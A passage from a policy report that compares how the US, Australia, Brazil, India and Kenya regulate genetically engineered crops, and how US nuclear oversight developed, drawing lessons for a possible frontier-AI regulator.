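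That record is good evidence against large, obvious harms but weaker evidence against slow or subtle ones, because no agency systematically studied engineered crops once they were on sale. USDA also found violations in only about 3 per cent of the permits and notifications it inspected from 2005 to 2007, but its inspectors had no money for routine genetic tests around the plots. Companies reported most of the known violations themselves.

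### StarLink

The best-known failure began with a restricted approval for StarLink, a maize engineered to make an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. The protein took longer to digest than those in other engineered maize, a trait of some allergens. In 1997 the company Plant Genetic Systems asked EPA to register StarLink for all uses, then in November asked for a temporary exemption covering only animal feed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *StarLink Corn Controversy*.

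EPA (1998) registered StarLink maize for animal feed, industrial uses such as ethanol, and growing more seed. Neither StarLink nor any maize grown within 660 feet of it could be used in human food. The registration capped planting at 120,000 acres, but less than a year later EPA (1999) raised the cap to 2.5 million.

In September 2000 a group opposed to genetic engineering announced that tests had found StarLink in taco shells. Kraft recalled more than 2.5 million boxes, and recalls eventually covered over 300 products. Aventis CropScience, which by then owned StarLink, agreed to buy back the year's crop for about $100 million, and farmers later won a settlement of $110 million. Economists estimated that maize producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue that season. Some people reported allergic reactions, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no evidence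 that Cry9C had caused them. The FDA did not withdraw its advice to test maize for the protein until April 2008, in a notice published with a new risk assessment by EPA (2008).

EPA approved StarLink on the assumption that the grain trade could keep it apart from other maize. Farmers, grain elevators and mills used the same equipment for food and feed, and buyers routinely accepted 2 to 7 per cent foreign matter in a shipment. The contaminated taco shells contained about 1 per cent StarLink. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology reports that many observers immediately criticised EPA for approving a feed-only maize when there was no system to keep it separate.

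EPA had the power to refuse StarLink's registration, so there was no gap in authority. It misjudged how farmers and merchants handle grain, a subject USDA knew far better. USDA had deregulated StarLink in 1998, but its legal test was whether the plant was a pest, so it had no reason to ask where the harvest would go. Requiring EPA to consult USDA about the restriction and answer its objections in writing might well have prevented the mistake. A single regulator might also have avoided it if it had employed people who understood grain elevators and listened to them.

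EPA fixed the problem without help from Congress. It stopped approving engineered pesticides for use in animal feed alone and began requiring companies to supply a quick test for detecting them.

A government that cleared the flaw-finder only for hospitals and banks would also be relying on the product staying with its approved users. That is more likely if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut off a customer. If the weights leak, restricting the model to hospitals and banks will be about as hard as keeping StarLink corn out of human food was.

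### Work done twice and work left undone

Mandel (2004), in *Gaps, Inexperience, Inconsistencies, and Overlaps*, counted at least twelve statutes and five agencies or services with authority over engineered plants and animals. Some of the duplication looks absurd. EPA and USDA both studied whether insecticidal maize harmed butterflies. EPA wanted to protect insects that farmers weren't trying to kill, while USDA was concerned that fewer butterflies might mean more of the weeds they eat.

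Agencies could also give companies different accounts of the same product. USDA found that cotton's wild relatives in the United States showed no definite tendency to become weeds. EPA found a risk that engineered cotton would cross with wild cotton in southern Florida, southern Arizona and Hawaii. Both findings could be right, since a wild plant can pick up a gene without becoming a weed, although Mandel treats them as opposite conclusions.

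Another of Mandel's examples, crops that survive a weedkiller, was out of date. Mandel said that USDA reviewed the plant, EPA reviewed the weedkiller, and nobody coordinated the two reviews. But GAO reports that the agencies had signed an agreement in 2002 to share their lists of field trials, petitions and registered weedkillers. The agencies could evidently fix an overlap once someone had pointed it out.

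The gaps are more worrying than the overlaps. USDA deregulated some insecticidal crops before EPA had registered them, assuming that EPA would stop insects from becoming resistant. USDA never checked that EPA had written rules to do this. After deregulation, growers no longer had to keep track of the plants, which made it harder for EPA to collect the data it needed.

GAO found a similar problem at the field-trial stage. Since 2006 the FDA had offered early safety reviews of new proteins in case a trial crop escaped into the food supply, but it relied on companies to volunteer for them. USDA received every application for a field trial and could have alerted the FDA to the unusual ones, but the two agencies had no formal way of sharing this information.

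The largest gap was in monitoring crops after they went on sale. GAO recommended that the three agencies jointly monitor marketed crops for unexpected effects on the environment, other farmers and food. USDA replied that its rules let it monitor only regulated plants that might be pests. EPA saw no need for more monitoring of engineered pesticides, and FDA saw none for food. Each answer was reasonable given that agency's role, but together they left no agency watching for these effects. A later GAO report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), still urged USDA to improve its oversight and learn more about the effects of unintended mixing between engineered and other crops.

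Overall, GAO judged coordination less harshly than Mandel did. Senior officials from the agencies met every month or two, and technical staff held monthly calls. Most of the officials GAO spoke to had no major concerns. But these officials were partly judging their own work, and the meetings had not produced a monitoring programme.

### Disputes over animals and mosquitoes

Engineered animals fit the old laws even less well than plants do. The FDA regulates the altered DNA in an animal as a drug because it is meant to change how the animal's body works. It applied this reasoning to a salmon that grows unusually fast. The main danger was that escaped fish would harm wild populations, yet EPA and USDA had both concluded they had no authority over the salmon. Mandel warned in 2004 that the FDA lacked expertise in ecology. The FDA approved the fish in 2015, and in November 2020 a federal court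 ruled that the agency had not properly assessed what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild.

The next month USDA proposed to take over regulating most engineered farm animals, including cattle, pigs and poultry. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the agriculture secretary announced an agreement on the transfer. Brett Giroir, a senior official at the health department, had signed it for the department, which oversees the FDA, but the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly refused to support it. The Biden administration did not carry out the transfer, and the FDA approved a disease-resistant pig in 2025.

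Both sides could cite the 1986 Framework, which made USDA the lead agency for animals and the FDA responsible for animal drugs. It had no procedure for deciding which agency was responsible for an animal whose own DNA was the drug. A change of president eventually settled the matter, and companies had to guess which agency they would deal with.

Responsibility for regulating the British company Oxitec's mosquitoes passed from one US agency to another twice. Oxitec engineers male mosquitoes whose offspring die young, so releasing enough of them shrinks a population that spreads dengue. The company applied to USDA for field trials in 2010, and USDA handed the case to the FDA in 2011. The FDA completed its environmental assessment in 2016. In October 2017 it decided that mosquitoes released to reduce mosquito numbers were pesticides, which EPA regulates. EPA allowed trials in 2020, and Oxitec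 began releases in Florida the next year. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body Congress created, notes that the mosquitoes had no commercial approval after 15 years, whereas Brazil had approved them in nine years.

The transfers between agencies, which the Commission blames for the delay, caused only part of it. Residents near the first planned site in Florida voted against a trial in 2016. Oxitec then replaced its original mosquito with a strain in which only the female offspring die, and the new strain needed its own evidence. On the Commission's timeline, the periods around the two handovers total about three years. Oxitec also had to satisfy the EPA after spending five years satisfying the FDA, and a single regulator would have spared it some of that work.

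### What a merger would not have fixed

Old statutes caused many of the failures that critics attribute to divided oversight. One way to separate the effects of the statutes from those of division is to imagine a single agency enforcing the same laws. There would have been one butterfly study instead of two, Oxitec would have stayed with the same officials, and field-trial reviewers could easily have told their food-safety colleagues about an unfamiliar protein. The dispute over farm animals would have been between two offices with the same boss.

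A merger would have left other failures in place. The merged agency still could not have made companies consult it about most engineered foods, because the existing scheme was voluntary. The FDA proposed in 2001 to require advance notice, but had not finished the rule by 2008 and thought it might no longer need one. A merger also would not have given anyone power over the growers of insecticidal crops. The EPA could regulate only the companies that sold the seed, and had to rely on those companies' contracts with farmers.

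Under the old laws, a product's legal status also depended on how its developer planned to use it. Mandel describes a maize engineered to make a substance known to kill insects. EPA did not regulate it as a pesticide because the developer wanted the substance for medical tests, even though this purpose did not change the plant's effect on insects.

USDA's authority had a similar weakness because it covered engineered plants mainly through a law on plant pests. In practice, a plant usually fell under that law because its new DNA came from a pest, such as a bacterium that causes plant disease. By 2011 a company had engineered a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass without any such DNA, and USDA concluded that it had no power over the plant, even though leaving out the pest DNA did not make the grass any safer.

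USDA proposed modernising its rules in 2008 and 2017, withdrew both proposals, and issued a new rule in May 2020. The rule exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that ordinary breeding could also produce. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because USDA had not adequately justified its exemptions, and the older rules came back into force. This failure took place inside one agency, so divided oversight did not cause it. The age of the statute explains only part of the failure, since the court objected to USDA's reasoning. But if a modern law had listed the exempt plants, USDA would not have had to defend the choice alone.

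Some incidents had little to do with gaps or overlaps in regulation. GAO counted six releases of unapproved or restricted crops into the food and feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. In one, Syngenta mislabelled its seed. In two others, traces of unapproved rice turned up in ordinary rice, and USDA investigated for a year without establishing how. An environmental group estimated the worldwide cost of the rice incidents at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. Government inspectors discovered only one of the six releases, in which maize engineered to make a pharmaceutical protein had got into soybeans. More inspectors would probably have helped more than reorganising the agencies.

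### Attempts at repair

Mandel wanted to keep the three agencies but divide the work by expertise. The FDA would judge all risks to human health, the EPA all risks to the environment, and the USDA all risks to crops and livestock. If a product raised several kinds of risk, the agency responsible for the most serious one would lead, and the company would submit its data once. Congress would also have to fill the gaps in the statutes.

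The government has mostly tried smaller repairs. In 2015 the Obama administration asked the agencies to clarify who did what because it had concluded that the system was hard for small companies to navigate, according to the White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016). The White House also wanted a long-term strategy and an expert study of future products. The final update, published in January 2017, explained the agencies' roles more clearly but could not change the laws behind them. Oversight of the mosquitoes moved to EPA nine months later, and the dispute over farm animals began within four years.

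In May 2024 the three agencies published a joint plan to simplify their rules, share more information about engineered microbes, and test an online tool that would show developers which agency might regulate their product. The need for such a tool 38 years after the Framework suggests that the earlier clarifications had not worked very well. The court ruling in December then removed the rule that USDA's part of the modernisation depended on.

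The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which examined the subject in an April 2025 report and a January 2026 follow-up paper, counts more than 15 federal offices with a role. In the 2026 paper, the commission names laws that predate biotechnology as the root cause of the delays, but many of the complaints it lists are about the division of responsibility among agencies. Developers can spend months or years finding out which process applies, and agencies ask for the same data without sharing it. Much of this evidence comes from developers, who have more reason to report unnecessary reviews than gaps in review. Even so, they overwhelmingly support keeping the Coordinated Framework.

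The Commission argues that slow approval threatens national security by driving research abroad while China moves faster. In frontier AI, officials more often cite security as a reason to hold a product back. The crop agencies' record also can't show how well civilian regulators work with military or intelligence agencies, because those agencies have no regular role in approving engineered crops.

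Most of the Commission's remedies would require the regulators to coordinate. It wants Congress to create an office within the Executive Office of the President that would bring them together regularly. For each type of product, the agencies would have to sign an agreement that names a lead agency, provides for data sharing, sets timelines and explains how to escalate disputes. Companies would submit one application, and the other agencies would contribute expertise but defer to the lead agency.

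As an example of such deference, the Commission says EPA could accept USDA's assessment of harm to insects and other species that a product isn't meant to affect. That would end the duplication in the butterfly studies, but Mandel would give the job to EPA. The National Research Council had criticised USDA for a lack of scientific rigour in some of its environmental assessments and for failing to evaluate effects on those same species. Naming either agency as the lead would save work, but if Congress picked the weaker reviewer, it would also remove the second check that might have caught that agency's mistakes.

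## One authority for modified crops in Australia, Brazil, India and Kenya

Australia has one law for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and one official who licenses them. Brazil, India and Kenya each rely on a central expert body to judge whether modified crops are safe, but ministers and courts have often stopped crops that these bodies had cleared. Supporters of a single regulator expect it to decide faster and more consistently than several agencies would. The four countries' records also show whether a single regulator's decisions last.

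### How Australia licenses a modified crop

Under Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, anyone who knowingly "deals with" a GMO without permission can go to prison for two years, or for five if the offence is likely to cause significant damage. Dealing includes experimenting with, breeding, growing, importing or transporting the organism. The version of the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2016) makes exceptions for some low-risk work. The Act covers organisms because of how they were made, whatever their intended use and wherever their new DNA came from, so the lawn grass that fell outside the US Department of Agriculture's powers would have needed a licence in Australia.

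Australia's Gene Technology Regulator, currently Raj Bhula, grants the licences. Nobody, not even the health minister, can tell the Regulator whether to grant a particular licence or what conditions to attach. But the health department supplies the Regulator's staff, computer systems and accounting, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). A standalone agency couldn't borrow these services, but the Regulator does so and still makes licensing decisions independently.

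The Act and the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Apply for a DIR licence* set out the steps for releasing a modified crop commercially:

1. The company applies to the Regulator.
2. The Regulator asks the states and territories, a technical advisory committee, certain federal agencies, the environment minister and any relevant local councils which risks to consider.
3. The Regulator's staff write a risk assessment and a plan for managing the risks, taking that advice into account.
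4. The Regulator publishes both documents, consults the same bodies again, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment, or 50 if the risk may be significant.
5. The Regulator decides, and may grant the licence only if satisfied that the company can manage any risks to people and the environment.

Field trials with limits on their size and controls on the organism's spread are exempt from the first round of consultation, but a biosafety committee must review the application before the Regulator sees it.

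The Regulator has 255 working days, or about a year, to decide on a commercial release. The limit for a controlled field trial is 150 working days, or 170 if the Regulator finds a significant risk. Days spent waiting for an applicant to answer questions do not count toward these limits.

The Regulator met the deadline for every licence decision in 2024–25. An earlier Regulator told the Indian trade magazine BioSpectrum that all ten decisions on release licences in 2006–07 were also on time. That is a reliable record, but applicants may have waited longer than the deadline suggests, because the countdown can be paused. The record is also weak evidence about commercial crops. Only one of the 12 release licences issued in 2024–25 was commercial, and it was for a puppy vaccine. The others covered six field trials of plants, four clinical trials in people and a trial of a horse vaccine.

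From the start of the scheme to June 2025, the Regulator issued 188 release licences. Applicants withdrew 19 applications, and seven more ended without approval. So few failures could mean that the Regulator is lenient, or that companies never submit weak applications, since the office encourages them to get in touch before they apply.

If licensing took a year, a frontier AI model might no longer meet the Frontier Model Forum's definition of "frontier" by the time it was approved.

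### The other agencies in an Australian approval

The Gene Technology Act adds to Australia's other laws without replacing any. The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority must register any insecticide that a crop makes itself, and it approves the use of weedkillers on crops that can survive them. A live modified vaccine needs a licence from the Regulator and registration by the medicines agency. Food Standards Australia New Zealand is responsible for food safety. APAARI (2017), an association of agricultural research institutions in Asia and the Pacific, explains that the Regulator advises these agencies but does not directly regulate products that are no longer alive, such as oil pressed from modified canola.

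A company that wants to sell an insect-resistant food crop in Australia therefore has to satisfy three bodies, as it would in the United States. Australia's advantage is that one agency has clear power over every live modified organism and must by law consult the others.

The bodies that the Regulator consults cannot veto a licence or delay one by not replying. Raj Bhula (2026) wrote to a rural council in Western Australia asking for advice by 22 May on a proposed release. Bhula warned that the evaluation would have to go ahead without the council's advice if none arrived, though the council could still comment on the finished risk assessment. Going ahead without a reply suits consultation well because an agency too busy to respond loses only one of its two chances to comment.

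Australia's "single" regulator is therefore closer to a lead body, and its policy is to align its process with those of the other agencies as far as the law allows. ControlAI's proposal would create much the same arrangement for AI, but Australian law also specifies who must consult whom, when, and what happens if nobody replies.

The scheme has been slow to modernise even though it has one regulator. In 2018 a review recommended matching scrutiny more closely to risk. The government consulted the public on amendments to the Act in late 2024 and on the regulations in early 2026. In June 2026 officials were still finalising those regulations, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026). Federal, state and territory governments oversee the scheme together, so they have to negotiate changes to it.

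### State bans on crops the Regulator had licensed

The Regulator considers only health and the environment. Australian states can still make laws about trade, and several used that power to ban crops that the Regulator had found safe.

In early 2003 the Regulator was considering applications from Monsanto and Bayer to grow modified food crops commercially. Western Australia's cabinet said it would draft a law to support a five-year moratorium, and the premier of New South Wales promised a ban of at least three years, according to Lab Online's *States, Feds divided on GM crops*. That July, the ministers who oversee the national scheme issued the *Gene Technology (Recognition of Designated Areas) Principle 2003* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2003). It recognises areas that a state sets aside for modified or unmodified crops "for marketing purposes". The Regulator must act consistently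 with it (National Gene Technology Scheme, *Policy principles*, 2003).

Western Australia banned modified crops statewide, with exceptions for canola and for cotton in one irrigation area. The law, which applied until October 2016, was based on marketing rather than safety, according to *Regulation of genetically modified crops in Australia* by the state's Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development. Bans ended in 2020 in mainland South Australia and in July 2021 in New South Wales, which had already exempted cotton and canola, according to *State Regulation of GM Crops* by the industry body CropLife Australia. Tasmania extended its ban by five years in the hope of a marketing advantage, Just Food reported.

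A national licence for modified canola was useless to a farmer in South Australia for well over a decade. By 2024–25, after more than 20 years of commercial approval, the Regulator considered weedkiller-tolerant canola safe enough to grow without a licence. The industry could reasonably complain that the rules differed between parts of the country even though Australia had a single regulator.

Separating safety from trade also allowed a state government that feared losing customers in Europe or Japan to say so openly, without having to claim that the Regulator's scientists were wrong. That probably made it easier for successive governments to leave the safety decisions alone.

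The form of the regulator only partly explains this stability. The states had agreed to the national scheme before the disputes over food crops began, and they could opt out of growing those crops. Public opinion was also fairly favourable by the 2020s, with 53 per cent of Australians supporting the use of gene technology in food in a survey published in 2024. Over the past five years, much of the Regulator's work has moved from crops to vaccines and gene therapies, which cause fewer disputes with neighbouring farmers.

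### Brazil's dispute over modified soya

Brazil set up an expert commission, CTNBio, under a 1995 law on genetic engineering. In June 1998 Monsanto asked it to approve a soya plant that survives the weedkiller Roundup, and the commission gave a favourable opinion, as Carvalho (2012) recounts. The decision took only months, but a dispute followed over whether the commission's opinion was enough for approval.

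The consumer group IDEC went to court to stop the soya, with help from Greenpeace. The federal environment agency, IBAMA, joined the case on IDEC's side but later withdrew, according to Embrapa, Brazil's state agricultural research company. For a time, one federal body was suing over a crop that another had approved. The main legal question was whether anyone could grow the soya commercially before a full study of its environmental impact. The commission thought its own review was enough, but the courts blocked commercial planting. Rios discusses the study requirement and the soya case at length in *Aspectos jurídicos da biossegurança no Brasil*.

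Farmers in southern Brazil planted the soya anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina. They could save seed from each harvest to plant the next, so they needed no help from Monsanto. In 2003 the government gave way, and Vice President José Alencar signed a decree allowing farmers who already had modified seed to plant it. The attorney general asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decree because nobody had carried out an environmental study, according to Just Food's *Brazil's GM soybean ruling comes under fire*. By the 2004–05 season, modified varieties covered an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the area planted with soya.

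The decree rewarded farmers who had broken the law, while those who had obeyed it still could not legally start growing the crop. A frontier AI regulator could face a similar problem if people were already running copies of a model when a court or agency ruled against its release.

### What the 2005 law changed in Brazil

*Revolução dos Transgênicos*, a book from Embrapa, describes the period after 1998 as regulatory chaos. According to the book, the government sent Congress a bill in late 2003, and the president signed it in March 2005 after a year and a half of heated debate. The new law restructured CTNBio and created a National Biosafety Council of ministers, as set out in *Law No. 11.105 of March 24, 2005 (Biosafety Law)* (2005), an English translation from WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency.

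The law made CTNBio's technical findings on biosafety binding on other federal agencies. The commission would also decide whether a modified crop needed environmental licensing, the central question in the soya case. The agriculture, health and environment agencies still registered and inspected products but could not repeat the safety review. If one of them disagreed with a commercial approval, it had 30 days to appeal to the council of ministers. At CTNBio's request, the council could also consider whether a release was in the country's economic and national interest.

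Under this arrangement, scientists settle disputes about safety, ministers settle disputes about national interest, and an agency that objects must do so quickly. *Trends in biotechnology and biosafety in Brazil* describes the law as an attempt to align the rules on GMOs with those of other branches of government.

At least two kinds of maize received clearance within three and a half years of the new law. The commission had cleared Bayer's Liberty Link maize by 2007. In July 2008 the council of ministers approved the commission's opinion in favour of Bt11, an insect-resistant maize, according to a compendium of Brazilian rules by CNPEM (2023), a research centre. CTNBio's 1998 approval of the soya, by contrast, had been held up in the courts for years.

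Factors other than the regulator's new powers contributed to this. Congress itself settled the largest dispute by directly authorising the sale of weedkiller-tolerant soya seed in the 2005 law. Before that reform, farmers had shown that a ban was hard to enforce, and the government had legalised part of their harvest. Companies may also have waited for the dispute to end before asking for approval of other crops. A simple count of approvals before and after 2005 would not separate these causes.

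The new law could stop IBAMA from reopening a safety decision, but a judge could still review whether the commission had done its work properly. In 2007 IDEC and other groups challenged the approval of Liberty Link maize. According to the campaign site GMWatch, a federal court later ruled against the commission because nobody had sufficiently studied the maize's effects in each of Brazil's main natural regions.

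### India's expert committee and its ministers

India's Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC) is a statutory expert body inside the environment ministry. It approved insect-resistant cotton in 2002, and no other modified crop has legally reached Indian farmers since.

In October 2009 the committee cleared Bt brinjal, an aubergine engineered to resist insects, which would have been India's first modified food crop. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public meetings in seven cities and imposed a moratorium in February 2010. He cited objections from state governments, the lack of agreement among scientists and the need for more independent tests. The moratorium had no end date, and the aubergine never received formal clearance, as S&P Global notes. Later in 2010 the government renamed the "approval committee" an "appraisal committee", which described its power more accurately.

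As minister, Ramesh had a defensible case for stepping in. Aubergine is a common food in India, farming is largely a matter for the states, and a committee of scientists had no mandate to decide whether the public should accept the crop. But his decision left companies and public laboratories unsure what evidence would end the moratorium. They could run another safety trial, but that would not persuade a state government whose objection was political.

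India had already considered copying Australia's unified structure, according to the BioSpectrum interview. In 2013 the government introduced a bill to create a Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India, which would have taken over the approval of modified organisms. Critics objected that the science ministry was sponsoring the regulator of a technology it promotes, and that the bill would weaken the states' influence. The bill lapsed in 2014 when Parliament's term ended. Passing it might have shortened the official process, but the states and campaign groups would still have objected to modified food.

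The next food crop took even longer. Researchers at Delhi University developed a mustard hybrid called DMH-11 and applied to release it in September 2015. The committee recommended it in May 2017, but the environment ministry received complaints and sent the proposal back in March 2018, according to Khan Global Studies' *Supreme Court Rules Against Commercial Sale and Release of GM Mustard*. The committee recommended it again in October 2022, and this time the ministry agreed. Opponents then went to the Supreme Court.

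In July 2024 two Supreme Court judges reached opposite conclusions on the approval of GM mustard in India. Justice B. V. Nagarathna would have cancelled it, partly because no representative of the Indian Council of Medical Research had attended the decisive meeting on 18 October 2022. She thought the committee had therefore not considered the effects on health, according to The New Indian Express' *Supreme Court issues split verdict on GM mustard approval*. She also criticised the committee for ignoring experts appointed by the court in 2012, who had advised a ban on weedkiller-tolerant crops. Justice Sanjay Karol held that the committee was itself an expert body, had considered the evidence, and was dealing with a question of policy.

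The medical council's absence from one meeting was a small failure of coordination, but it gave Justice Nagarathna a reason to strike down seven years of work. Verdictum's *SC Issues Split Verdict on GM Mustard Approval* reports her broader point that an agency can't replace the procedure in a statute with a different one. Requiring the council's written view before the committee voted would have delayed the meeting but removed the objection to its absence.

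The judges did agree that courts may review the committee's decisions, and they told the government to write a national policy on modified crops. They also told it to check experts' past records and make them declare conflicts of interest (Digital Supreme Court Reports, 2024).

The mustard question went to a larger bench and was still there in October 2026. That month the lawyer Prashant Bhushan asked the court to hear a separate petition, filed in 2025, which accuses senior officials of defying the 2024 judgment by releasing new kinds of rice before the national policy was ready. The court had not yet heard it, according to Amar Ujala's *जीएम फसलों से पारंपरिक किस्मों को नुकसान* (2026).

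Indian farmers, like Brazilian farmers before them, have planted modified crops without approval. A study estimates that unapproved modified cotton covered 24 to 30 per cent of India's cotton area in 2025–26, according to The Tribune's *HTBt cotton*. Most of this cotton tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray instead of weeding by hand. Two or three sprayings cost about 750 to 850 rupees an acre, while hand weeding costs 12,000 to 15,000. Seed companies commissioned the study and have a reason to make illegal competition look large, but the difference in cost makes widespread planting easy to believe.

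More than 80 experts called for faster, science-based approvals in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Experts call for overhaul of GM, GE crops framework*. The seed industry's federation helped organise their meeting. Faster approvals would help with disputes about evidence, but critics of the weedkiller-tolerant mustard are also worried about its effect on farming. *More than weeds* (Prasanna, Kishnan and Ravikanth, 2026) describes the objection that the mustard doesn't suit smallholders who grow several crops together and would make them depend on costly chemicals. A safety authority could find the plant harmless without addressing that objection.

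### Kenya's cabinet and its biosafety authority

Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 created a National Biosafety Authority to approve modified organisms. On 8 November 2012 the cabinet banned their import, shortly after a French study reported tumours in rats that ate modified maize. The cabinet acted on its own, although judging such evidence was the authority's job. The journal that published the study retracted it a year later, but the ban stayed in place.

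Despite the ban, the government approved insect-resistant cotton for farmers in 2020. The cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October 2022, during a severe drought and a few weeks after President William Ruto took office. In its decision, which Kenya Law (2025) reproduces in part, the cabinet cited the recommendation of a task force on modified food and the biosafety authority's guidelines. The authority had existed throughout the ban, so the change of government and the food shortage explain the timing better than the form of the regulator does.

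In October 2023 Kenya's Environment and Land Court rejected a challenge to the government by the Law Society of Kenya. The court found that the country had a "robust biosafety regulatory framework", according to Down To Earth's *Kenya's High Court dismisses anti-GMO cases, clearing way for cultivation, import*. *Kenya* (2024), by Alliance for Science, a group that supports biotechnology, reports that one reason was that the Biosafety Act requires the authority to work closely with the public health department. In India, by contrast, the lack of a health representative hurt the committee.

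The same judgment also showed that releasing modified maize required an environmental impact assessment licence as well as the authority's approval, even though the Biosafety Act did not mention such a licence (Kenya Law, 2023). Kenya's single biosafety authority therefore shares control of releases with the environmental regulator, much as CTNBio unwillingly did before 2005.

In November 2024 Kenya's High Court followed the earlier judgment and dismissed more petitions. But on 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal ordered the government not to allow imports of modified crops and food until the court had decided an appeal by the Kenyan Peasants League. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about serious harm justifies caution, according to Kenya News Agency's *GMO Court Battles Intensify* (2025). They thought keeping the ban would best serve the public while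 the legal questions remained open, according to The Star's *Civil society groups, farmers laud ruling to halt GMO importation* (2025).

Kenya also approved an insect-resistant maize in 2025, but High Court orders suspended its release, according to Capital FM's *Kenya clears GM cassava after trials, awaits commercial release* (2026). A modified cassava had passed field trials by January 2026 and was waiting for commercial approval. In June a court in Kisumu finished hearing the maize case and asked for written arguments by July. At the hearing, the authority defended its capacity to regulate, according to KBC's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya*. An official told reporters that month that cotton was still the only modified crop approved for commercial growing, according to The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026).

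The authority relies on other agencies even at the border. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it told customs officers and plant health inspectors that all GMO imports needed its clearance, and asked them to help enforce this. It had given them the customs codes of the products to look for. Customs officers see every declared shipment, so the authority could hardly enforce the rule without them.

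### When ministers can overrule the experts

In each of these cases, expert clearance came years before most farmers could lawfully plant the crop, if they ever could.

| Crop | Experts cleared it | What then stopped it | When farmers could lawfully grow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller-tolerant canola, Australia | 2003 | State bans on marketing grounds | At different times in different states, and only from 2020 in mainland South Australia |
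| Weedkiller-tolerant soya, Brazil | 1998 | Court orders | From 2003 for farmers who already had seed, and from 2005 for others |
| Insect-resistant aubergine, India | 2009 | A minister's moratorium | Not by October 2026 |
| Mustard hybrid, India | 2017, and again in 2022 | The environment ministry, then the Supreme Court case | Not by October 2026 |
| Insect-resistant maize, Kenya | 2025 | High Court orders | Not by June 2026 |

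These are the disputed crops, so they make central regulators look worse than a random sample would. We also can't tell from them whether several agencies would have done better. The US agencies, which share jurisdiction, approved dozens of crops while India's central committee got one to farmers, but the two countries also differ in their courts, politics and farm sizes.

The cases show that the time experts take to decide may matter less than what happens afterwards. CTNBio cleared the soya in months, but disputes kept that decision from taking effect for almost seven years. A government that wants a fast AI regulator could easily focus on deadlines for testing and neglect who can reverse the result.

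There are good reasons to let ministers reverse the regulator's decision. They answer to voters, and they can weigh jobs, trade and foreign policy, which a safety regulator usually can't. Some releases also divide the public so deeply that people would not accept a decision by unelected scientists for long. But a minister might act on a frightening headline or do a favour for an industry, and then present the decision as scientific.

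Ministers' role in decisions on modified crops differs among the four countries. Australian ministers can set general principles in advance, after consulting the Regulator and its advisers, but can't decide a particular application. In an emergency, the responsible minister can permit a GMO without a licence, with advice from the Regulator on the risks. Brazilian agencies have a deadline for appealing to ministers, but India's environment ministry had no deadline for sending back the modified mustard application. Kenya's cabinet acted outside the approval process.

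Suppose a single AI authority cleared the flaw-finder for release, and the health minister feared that hospitals could not patch their equipment in time. Under Australian-style rules, ministers could already have adopted a principle that hospitals get two months' early access to any such model, and the authority would apply it to every developer. Under Brazilian-style rules, the health ministry could appeal to a council of ministers before the release, although 30 days might be too long a wait for hospitals that needed the model for defence. A cabinet acting as Kenya's did in 2012 could ban every model with similar abilities, including those hospitals were using to find their own flaws, and nobody would know what evidence could end the ban.

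## Civilian and military authority over nuclear power and exports

Frontier AI has military as well as civilian uses. The United States has long given civilian agencies authority over such technologies in two ways. An independent regulator oversees civilian nuclear reactors but not military ones. The Commerce Department is in charge of exports of dual-use goods, and the security departments can challenge its decisions.

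### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the army's wartime bomb programme. Five civilians ran it, but the law gave weapons priority, and a committee of military officers relayed the Pentagon's views. The AEC spent 70 per cent of its money on weapons in its first 15 years, according to *DNFSB*, a Library of Congress history of safety oversight at the weapons sites.

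In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make weapons, encourage the new industry and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that a single agency could not combine these jobs, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's confidence in its safety work because it put weapons and promotion first.

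The conflict was visible by 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC kept this warning from Michigan's governor and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, then granted a conditional construction permit (Ponangi and Lutz, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, 2025). Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026).

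Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of safety reports. The Joint Committee's staff also considered splitting the AEC, but thought the industry was too young. The AEC came to the same conclusion in 1961.

In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling might fail. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests proved little about real plants. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, while it worked on new safety rules. Utilities wanted faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new generation of reactors. The AEC was trying to protect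 nuclear power rather than a military secret. The news came out and made the AEC look as if it had ignored safety.

Having a single agency for everything nuclear also left gaps. Nuclear plants returned warm water to rivers and lakes, which could harm fish, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused to regulate this because it read the 1954 Atomic Energy Act as covering only radiation, and the courts agreed. The AEC also opposed bills to give it this power unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive.

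### The split of 1974

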